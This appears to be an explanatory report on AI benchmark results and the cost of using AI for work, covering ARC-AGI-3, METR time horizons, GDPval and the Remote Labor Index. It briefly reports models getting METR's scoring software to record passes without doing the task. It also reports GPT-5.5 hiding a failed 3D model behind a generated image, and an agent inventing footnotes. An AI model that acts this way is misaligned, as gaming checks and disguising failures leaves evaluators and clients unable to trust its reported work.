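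Part of this rise probably came from practice on similar puzzles. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the correct ARC colour for each number, although the prompt never mentioned ARC or its colours. The model couldn't have memorised the answers to the private puzzles, because it had never seen them. But a developer can generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the ones that worked. A model trained this way needs much less of the ability the test is meant to measure, which is handling new problems.

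Results on ARC-AGI-3 support this suspicion. GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% on both older tests but only 7.8% on the new one. These are scores on the private games under the foundation's standard settings:

| 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

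The first scores were extremely low. In a five-level game, someone who completes only the tutorial level at human pace gets 6.7%, so a model that scores 0.50% was failing even most of the tutorials. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that models mistook a game for one they already knew, or beat a level without learning how the game worked.

GPT-6 Astra was much better at this. It kept compact notes, in a shorthand it invented, on where objects were, what the controls did and which steps remained. Its 62.7% score could mean that it finished every level in about 26% more actions than the human baseline, or that it matched people on some games and got stuck on others.

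### Why one model scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

The foundation reported both 62.7% and 99.9% for Astra on the same private games on the same day. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what the model can see and remember. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises old material when the conversation gets too long.

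ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, including these four:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
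| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The 99.9% is the best of six runs, but the lowest Adapter score was 96.7%, so picking the best run made little difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra did better in the Adapter with reasoning turned off than in the standard harness at maximum effort. News reports compared Astra's 99.9% in the Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is with Astra's 62.7% in the standard harness.

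OpenAI had complained in July that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest material once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, which is about 40 screens of 4,096 cells at one character per cell. With reasoning retained and old material summarised, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. That score was still below OpenAI's 48% estimate for the average tester.

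The foundation has a good reason to be wary of special harnesses. In one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers at Duke University had developed on a few of the public games. In another game, it scored 0% with and without the harness. Much of the intelligence behind the 97.1% score came from the people who wrote the harness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet's rule excludes software made for the benchmark but allows general settings available to all of a provider's customers. He accepts that providers will use different settings, as long as they report the settings and the cost.

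By that rule the Provider Adapter is part of the system. This is the right choice for a comparison with people, because human testers kept their reasoning from one key press to the next. The standard harness is more useful for comparing models from different companies, because it gives all of them the same interface. But the dependence on a harness complicates claims about training compute, since parameters from the same training run scored above or below the human baseline depending on the software around them.

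In a third harness, the foundation let Astra write and run code, which it used to build its own maze solvers and tools for predicting how guards would move. This setup is harder to justify as a comparison with people, because the human testers had neither a computer to program nor a scratch pad.

People also had the advantage of seeing a coloured picture, while the models received each screen as text. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that the text format isn't what holds models back, because they can solve games in it with the right strategy. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues instead that perception matters more than planning. If so, the low early scores partly measured how hard it is to see a shape in 4,096 numbers.

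At maximum effort in the Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could solve the games. This is strong evidence that a model can learn a small, unfamiliar system from little experience, but weaker evidence of general efficiency, because the model's thinking didn't count against it, while people had at most 30 minutes per game and earned a bonus for finishing rather than for using fewer actions. The foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world.

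### What a task costs

The price of solving an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle has fallen enormously. These costs are per puzzle attempted:

| Test taker | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 1,024 samples, December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| o3 preview, 6 samples, December 2024 | 75.7% | $26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, early 2026 | 98% | $0.52 |
| Online workers | 60% | About $2 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than the more expensive o3 run at about 1/8,800 of the cost. The o3 costs are uncertain because OpenAI never sold the preview, so the foundation had to use other models' prices. Using an earlier price list, Chollet and colleagues estimated $200 and $20,000 for the two o3 runs.

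The online workers received $10 for five puzzles, plus a possible $1 bonus. ARC Prize said it paid people roughly $5 per puzzle, so the best AI now costs between a tenth and a quarter as much as people on this test.

For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation put the human cost at $17 per puzzle, including the fee for attending, but thought the true minimum was closer to $2 to $5. GPT-5.2 cost $1.90 per puzzle but solved only about half the puzzles.

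People are still much cheaper on ARC-AGI-3. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. Human testers cost $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they finished. Even if only half of their attempts succeeded, each finished game would cost about $31, less than a tenth of Astra's price.

The foundation also compares Astra's bill with the cost of the electricity a human brain would use, 0.067 cents per game. This comparison has some biological interest, but it is misleading about economic cost because employers pay for people's time, not their brains' energy. The testers' fee isn't the cost of replacing a worker either, because a job involves much more than short puzzles with clear answers.

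### Why the first success is expensive

o3 used about 56,000 tokens per sample in both runs. The extra money in the expensive run bought more samples, 1,024 per puzzle instead of 6. If a model solves a puzzle with probability p on each try, the chance of at least one correct answer in k independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 2%, six tries have an 11% chance of producing at least one correct answer, and 1,024 tries are almost certain to. But the system can submit only two answers, so it must also pick out the right one. It could choose the most common answer, which works when the wrong answers differ from one another. OpenAI hasn't published how o3 chose its answers, though the foundation guessed that a second model evaluated the attempts.

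Developers can then train the next model on the chains of reasoning that worked. If this raises p from 2% to 60%, two tries are enough 84% of the time and the other thousand are unnecessary. The developer pays once, in training, for what users previously paid for on every puzzle. Cheaper chips, smaller models and better software lower the price further. For example, the Adapter used 49% fewer tokens on the game-and-setting combinations that Astra solved in both harnesses.

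In the standard harness, Astra cost about half as much at maximum reasoning effort as with no reasoning. This is probably because a model that understands a game makes fewer useless moves, and each move requires another request.

When a gain depends on extra inference, its total cost grows with the number of tasks. Suppose a developer could get the same improvement from either another 1e26 FLOP of training, for about $140 million, or an extra $10 of inference per task. Training would become cheaper after 14 million tasks. Extra inference is therefore a good way to show that something is possible, but it is expensive to provide to millions of people. Because each task also uses more compute, a fixed stock of chips can serve fewer users at the higher level of ability.

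Different measures of AI prices can seem to disagree because they cover different parts of this calculation:

cost per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt / share of attempts that succeed

Epoch AI has tracked a steep fall in the price per token for a given level of performance, but that doesn't guarantee cheaper tasks. If the price per token falls tenfold but a new model uses 20 times as many tokens, each attempt costs twice as much. The cost per solved task then falls only if the success rate more than doubles.

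Measuring the price of a fixed benchmark score avoids most of this problem. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this price falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, even though running the newest models on benchmarks is getting more expensive. ARC-AGI fits this pattern, since a high score on the 2019 puzzles now costs cents, while a record score on the 2026 games costs hundreds of dollars per game.

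ARC-AGI-1 prices fell faster than that, by a factor of at least 50 in just over a year. That pace is a poor basis for forecasting other prices, because o3's search was unusually wasteful and later models had probably been trained on similar puzzles. Astra's price per game would have to fall about 19-fold to match the $18 a successful human tester receives. If it fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, that would take 15 to 22 months.

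## METR's task lengths: how long, how reliably, and on what work

ARC-AGI-3 games last minutes and have little in common with paid work. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests AI on tasks closer to a software engineer's job, some of which take people more than 20 hours. It reports each model's 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The best models' 50% time horizon rose from about four minutes in 2023 to at least 16 hours in early 2026.

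### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity and times them on each task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. If three engineers finish in 2, 4 and 8 hours, the length is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, or 4 hours.

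The model then attempts the same task, usually six or eight times, with the same instructions and similar tools. Software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

Models usually succeed less often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which falls smoothly from near 100% to near zero. The formula that METR (2026) gives can be rewritten as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and h is the length at which p is 50%. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that best match the model's passes and fails. Suppose the best fit for a model is h = 4 hours and β = 1:

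| Length of task for a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

This model's 50% horizon is 4 hours and its 80% horizon is 1 hour. With a steeper slope (β = 2), the 80% horizon would be 2 hours.

A four-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The model's chance of success on an individual four-hour task can also be far from 50%. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

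### From four minutes to sixteen hours

| Model | Year | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Version of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | | January 2026 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 214 minutes | | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | Original tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes | About 1 hour | After the March 2026 correction |
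| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | At least 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes | After the March 2026 correction |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

The last column matters because METR has changed its calculation twice. In January 2026, it moved to a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026). GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks and more than 50% longer on the larger set.

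In March, METR fixed a mistake that had made its curves slightly too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and tended to raise those of weak models. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee uses METR's corrected chart to list GPT-4 at 4 minutes and GPT-5 at 3 hours. That is about a 45-fold increase, compared with 61-fold on the January figures. Mythos Preview's horizon is now at least 5.3 times GPT-5's, up from at least 4.5 times before the correction.

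Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and later estimates put the doubling time closer to four months. But doublings don't all require the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. They found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking people 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in horizons after GPT-4 probably reflected a fairly small gain in ability.

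The series also can't show what horizon a 1e26 FLOP run buys, because nobody appears to have published compute estimates for its 2026 models.

### What the 80% horizon means for unsupervised use

Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. Someone who gives it three-hour tasks like METR's and uses the results unchecked should expect about one in five to be wrong. As with the bookkeeper's invoices, the cost of finding the wrong results can cancel out the savings from the rest.

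A 50% success rate can still be useful when the work is easy to check. A programmer with reliable automatic tests can discard a failed attempt and run the model again. This helps only if the failure was partly due to chance. GPT-5 failed every attempt on a third of the tasks near its horizon, so rerunning it would probably not have helped with those.

Many employers need a success rate above 80%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more short tasks. Extending the curve through Mythos Preview's two figures gives a 95% horizon of about 30 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes. These estimates are rough, partly because the 16-hour figure is only a lower limit and METR's curve tends to be too shallow. METR found that other reasonable curves could as much as double recent models' 80% horizons.

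METR's time horizons depend heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9. This happened because the best-fitting curve was steeper without those odd failures on easy tasks. A model could therefore become more reliable on simple work and get a lower headline figure.

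### Too few long tasks

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, and none is longer than 30 hours. To locate a model's limit, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest. Its gain of more than 90% over earlier models may be partly noise, since METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours.

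The human times are uncertain too. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and used an expert's estimate, and few of the long tasks have measured times. METR calculates that 80% of these estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. When task lengths are uncertain, the longest ones are more likely to be overestimates, which inflates the best models' horizons. Using one of its methods, METR estimates that correcting for this would lower those horizons by about 30%, but anything from no change to a 60% cut is possible.

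Another correction lengthens the horizons instead. METR's task lengths leave out failed human attempts, which can make a hard task look short. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including them raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single model's horizon.

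Cheating can affect the measured horizon more than either correction. A model sometimes gets the scoring software to record a pass without doing the task as intended. METR looks for such runs and has people review them, but it still has to decide how to count them. Depending on that decision, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, which equals about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months.

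On November 20, 2026, METR published results on a new set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The set includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), relaying reporting by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. But most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so the one-week figure is less certain than the earlier figures in minutes and hours.

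### From a day's task to a job

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people share the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR itself rejects the inference that AI with an 8-hour time horizon can automate jobs.

One reason is that the people METR times are new to the material, like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who has worked on the same software for years could be much faster. The writer and investor Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites an estimate that the difference could be as much as tenfold. An 8-hour task in METR's set might then take an experienced person only 48 minutes.

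The tasks also mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use. METR found that horizons in these areas grew at similar rates but differed greatly in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

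Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs because each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that software can score. Lee points out that real tasks often depend on other people and other tasks, and that the goal may change along the way. METR found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when scoring considered the overall quality of the work instead of only an automatic test. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning works best on tasks that software can score, so METR's original set favours work that developers can most easily train models to do.

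In the November results, METR tested judgment directly by asking models to design AI evaluations that its own researchers could use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are only a few judgment tasks, but they show progress. According to Faisal, Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier was clearly below it.

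Records from AI companies suggest how large the gap with real work is. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its AI systems completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. These rates put the 50% horizon on this work at roughly two or three hours, far short of a week.

Naam calculates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or impossible tasks, and 9 minutes at Google. He compares these with projections from METR's chart that are 33 and 41 times higher, but those projections go beyond what METR had measured. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes is about 12 times the OpenAI figure and 21 times the Google one. If experienced staff are up to ten times faster than METR's testers, that alone could explain much of the difference. The comparison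 is rough because the companies' figures cover different models and tasks.

### Can a long project be divided?

Managers divide a year-long project into tasks that take people hours or days, so a model that can do each of these tasks might be able to do the whole project.

Splitting the work into short tasks suits some projects. METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each do one. A model with a one-hour horizon on such problems can already work through the whole list. METR reserves "long" for work that doesn't split so easily, such as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem and nobody can write all the instructions in advance.

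Dividing a long task into shorter ones can make the work more reliable because each piece can be checked before the next one starts. Without those checks, if a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of human work, ten one-hour tasks are as likely to all succeed as a single ten-hour task.

Suppose a 150-hour project is divided into 50 three-hour tasks, and a model has an 80% chance of success on each. Without checks, the chance that all 50 succeed is about 1 in 70,000. If a check catches every failure and each new attempt has a fresh 80% chance, the model needs only about 63 attempts on average to finish. Some tasks may fail every time, but if there are five of those, a person would do only 15 of the 150 hours.

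The reply is therefore a good argument that AI could do most of the hours of work in a long project well before it can do the whole project alone. Someone still has to divide up the work, explain each piece and check that the results fit together. That takes knowledge of the whole project, which METR's tasks are designed not to require. Whether an employer saves money depends on how long this coordination takes.

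METR has also tested models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a project that comes in small, checkable pieces. Volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and 82 improvements have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on one of the records. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress.

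METR estimates that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% improvement, though this figure is very uncertain. The best model gave better value than people only up to a budget of about $3,300. Volunteers had already found many of the improvements, which made further progress difficult, and newer models may do better. But even though the work could be checked automatically and done in small steps, the models didn't stay ahead of people as budgets grew. Two of the project's most active contributors told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

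## Tests on paid work: GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

METR's tasks come mostly from software, and a program can grade most of the answers. Two tests from autumn 2025 cover a much wider range of paid work and use human judges. GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on OpenAI's GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests compare a model's work with a professional's, so someone who saw only one score could badly misjudge how useful the model is to an employer.

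### How GDPval works

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations that together earn about $3 trillion a year. They are the mainly computer-based occupations with the highest total earnings in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks modelled on their own work. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and the professional's finished product. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote from a customer's request and a price spreadsheet. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

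Another expert from the same occupation then read the request and ranked the model's work against the professional's, with both unlabelled. Comparisons took more than an hour on average. The experts could sometimes guess which was which from the style, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so many of these rankings were close.

In GDPval's first results, experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons, the highest share of any model. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score of 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

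The original scores come from 220 tasks that OpenAI has published, so developers can tune their models to them. Brand and Burnham also found that about 5% of the published tasks assume a date that has since passed, which lets a model with web access look up what happened next. Looking up outcomes on so few tasks can't explain a 37-point rise, but tuning might explain some of it.

OpenAI seems to be moving to a harder version of GDPval. The results in its *GPT-6 Astra* don't include GDPval, and in November the company announced gains on GDPval v2, an internal test with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by 6.2 points but gives neither model's score, so the gain doesn't show how close either model is to a professional. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent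 testing firm, still runs the original tasks on new models, but it ranks them against each other and not against people.

### Why "474 times cheaper" became 1.18 times

A professional's work on a GDPval task costs $361 on average, at median wages. GPT-5 produced its version 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper, for about 76 cents. But those ratios assume that an employer uses every result without reading it. Experts took 109 minutes on average to assess a piece of work, which costs $86. If the professional also has to redo whatever isn't good enough, the expected cost is

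cost = inference + review + (1 − w) × professional's cost

where w is the share of the model's work that beats the professional's. For GPT-5, w was 39%, so the cost is $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361, or about $307.

| How the employer uses GPT-5 | Speed compared with a professional alone | Cost compared with a professional alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything unread | 90 times faster | 474 times cheaper |
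| Review one attempt, redo it if necessary | 1.12 times faster | 1.18 times cheaper |
| Review and retry until an attempt is good enough | 1.39 times faster | 1.63 times cheaper |

GPT-4o was even cheaper, at 1/5,172 of the professional's cost, but it won only 12.5% of its comparisons. Reviewing its work and redoing the failures therefore cost about 11% more than not using it.

The retry figures are accurate only if every new attempt has the same chance of success. In METR's results, GPT-5 failed some tasks every time, so 1.63 is probably too high. But a person who rewrites the instructions after each failure could improve the odds.

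Better models increase the savings, but the cost of review limits them. With GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% and other costs unchanged, the total would be about $141 per task, or 2.6 times cheaper than a professional. Even a perfect model that cost nothing to run would need $86 of review, so it would be at most 4.2 times cheaper unless people checked its work faster or less often.

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out the time employers spend reviewing people's work, the chance that this work is unusable, and the cost of catastrophic mistakes. When other experts rated the GPT-5 work that had lost, their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". They rated about 29% of it bad or worse, including about 3% that they called catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. Catastrophic mistakes therefore appeared in at most 2% of everything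 GPT-5 produced, but a few of them could cost more than the model saves on all the other tasks.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses projects that freelancers had already finished. The researchers came from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. They bought most of the projects from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, paying an average of $41 for each sample of past work. The 240 projects include architecture, product design, video animation, games and data analysis. Each includes the brief, the input files, the finished work, and the freelancer's reported price and hours. The median project cost $200 and took 11.5 hours, but some large ones raise the averages to $633 and 29 hours.

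An AI agent receives the brief and the files and must deliver the whole project. Three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether it meets the brief equally well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because almost all the work failed. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers reduced this problem by auditing every success.

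When the Remote Labor Index launched, the best agent was Manus, a commercial product that completed six projects, or 2.5%. It would have earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Grok 4 completed five projects and GPT-5 completed four. Grok 4's result is useful because its training compute was probably about 5e26 FLOP, and few other models have both a compute estimate and a score on paid work. With the software of 2025, a training run well above 1e26 FLOP was not enough for a model to do most freelance projects alone.

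The evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. One typical failure was a video that lasted 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes. The test conditions probably caused some of these failures. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had only an hour per project and lacked much of the software they needed.

Remote Labor Index scores rose sharply in 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* give Fable 5 16.1%, which is about one project more.

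By then, the researchers had also improved the agents' setup, letting them spend up to 24 hours on a project, use more than 30 professional programs and revise their work after criticism from a second AI agent. The spending limit was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. The better setup doesn't explain the whole rise, since Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% after the researchers had extended the time limit and added software.

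### Why GPT-5.5 scores 85% on one test and 6% on the other

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| Context | Everything necessary is in the task | Everything necessary is in the task |
| Standard | As good as a professional's work | As good as a professional's work and acceptable to a client |
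| GPT-5 | 39% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

The evidence that project length explains the difference in results is weak. Models did worse on GDPval's longer tasks, but on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. The models couldn't do some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music, yet they took minutes to make digital art that takes a person hours. METR's time horizons therefore don't carry over to this kind of work.

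File types probably matter more. A language model can read a report it has written, but to check an animation it must open the right program, watch the result and identify what looks wrong. The early successes on the Remote Labor Index were mostly in audio editing, image generation, writing and simple data visualisation. When asked for a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model and made the attractive picture with an image generator, which hid the failure until evaluators opened the 3D file. The researchers also tested an automated judge, which gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, nearly three times its real score.

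This choice of work also makes the Remote Labor Index a poor guide to office jobs in general. It excludes projects that evaluators couldn't inspect in a web viewer, including back-end programming, which models do well. It also excludes work that requires talking to clients or working in a team, which would probably be harder for models.

Freelance projects also tend to require more files than GDPval tasks, which usually need just one. One client wanted a 3D model of earbuds and five animations of their features. If an agent had an independent 70% chance of getting each of those six files right, it would get all six right only about 12% of the time.

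The tests' different standards for acceptable work probably widen the gap further. In GDPval, an expert who has to choose between two reports may prefer the better-looking one despite an error, and Brand and Burnham note that nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the judges considered a customer's needs. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index judge whether a client would accept the work.

Both tests supply everything the model needs, so missing context doesn't explain the difference. But a high GDPval score can exaggerate a model's value in an office, partly because office workers also have to find the right information. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut their prompts to 42% of the original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse.

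Newer tests make models search for the information themselves. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes projects spread across thousands of emails, messages and data files. Claude Fable 5 did best but met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. In November 2026, SemiAnalysis published GDPx, whose finance tasks include a mock company purchase with about 2,000 files. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports a top score of 12%, and scores of zero for nearly every model in finance and law.

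These tests are deliberately difficult, and safety filters lowered some of the GDPx scores, so 12% isn't an estimate of how much ordinary office work AI can do. The prices are still informative. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), the top model, Claude Opus 5.5, cost $51.41 per task attempted, or about $430 per task completed successfully. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 10.9% at $16.29 per attempt, or about $150 per success.

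### One writer's job

In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a staff writer tried to hand over three real tasks to AI agents, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each:

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Writer's date for a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | The site worked, but its forecasts were wrong and features were missing | Late 2027 |
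| Write an article from supplied data | Readable, but with so many small errors that the writer would rather start again | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | Copied the main text to one site and invented the footnotes | Mid-2028 |

Moving the article takes the writer about two hours and needs no special expertise, yet the agents did worst on it. One agent's cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled version to more than 10,000 subscribers. The article-writing agent received about 40 comments over two rounds, fixed some problems and introduced others.

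This is one person's judgment of three tasks that were chosen because they were hard for AI, and the models are now old. But when Epoch AI tested newer models on its own work in November, they also fell short of its standard for employees.

The writer doesn't expect to lose the job as soon as AI can do all three tasks. For example, if AI wrote better podcast questions than the staff, they would spend more time on follow-up questions during the recording. Jobs can change like this many times before nothing is left for a person to do, and it is hard to predict which parts will last longest.

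### When using AI saves money

The writer rejected the AI's article because fixing it would have taken more work than starting again. An employer can make the same kind of comparison in dollars. Suppose a person does a task for $200, an AI attempt costs $10, and checking the result costs $40. If the attempt fails, the person does the task after all. With a success rate of p, the expected cost is

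$10 + $40 + (1 − p) × $200

| Success rate | AI attempt | Checking | Person redoing failures | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $10 | $40 | $150 | $200 |
| 50% | $10 | $40 | $100 | $150 |
| 80% | $10 | $40 | $40 | $90 |

The employer breaks even at a 25% success rate, because each attempt costs $50, a quarter of what the person charges. At an 80% success rate, free inference would save only $10 per task, while halving the cost of checking would save $20. Even a rapid fall in inference prices would therefore make little difference here.

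The median project in the Remote Labor Index also costs $200. Fable 5 succeeds on 15.8% of projects, so a client would save money on such projects only if an attempt and the checking together cost less than $32. The spending limit for the attempt alone was $150, so a client who gave Fable 5 every project would probably lose money. A client could still save by using it only for the kinds of work it does well, since its results vary widely between projects.

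Mazeika and colleagues use a measure called autoflation, which is how much the total cost of completing the projects falls when each is done in the cheapest way that succeeds. It leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of checking the work, so it shows what a client would save by knowing in advance which projects the AI would get right.

Undetected errors can reverse the result. Suppose the AI succeeds 80% of the time, but the checker misses one failure in ten. The person then redoes 18% of the tasks, and 2% go to customers with a serious mistake. If each mistake costs $10,000, perhaps because a quote leaves out an expensive part, the expected cost is

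$10 + $40 + 0.18 × $200 + 0.02 × $10,000 = $286

The AI now costs $86 more per task than the person. If doubling the spending on checking to $80 halved the number of missed mistakes, it would be worthwhile, but the AI's total cost per task would still be $228.

People make expensive mistakes too. If the person makes one in every 200 tasks, their work costs $250 once those mistakes are counted. The cost of using AI with the original $40 check rises to $295, because the person can make the same mistakes on the tasks they redo. Using AI becomes cheaper only if the person makes such mistakes on more than about 1% of tasks.

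The number of mistakes the checker misses is the hardest number for an employer to find out, and it may rise as models improve. In the test with thousands of files, weaker models failed in obvious ways, such as overlooking relevant files or producing unusable results. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that a checker could find only by comparing several sources.

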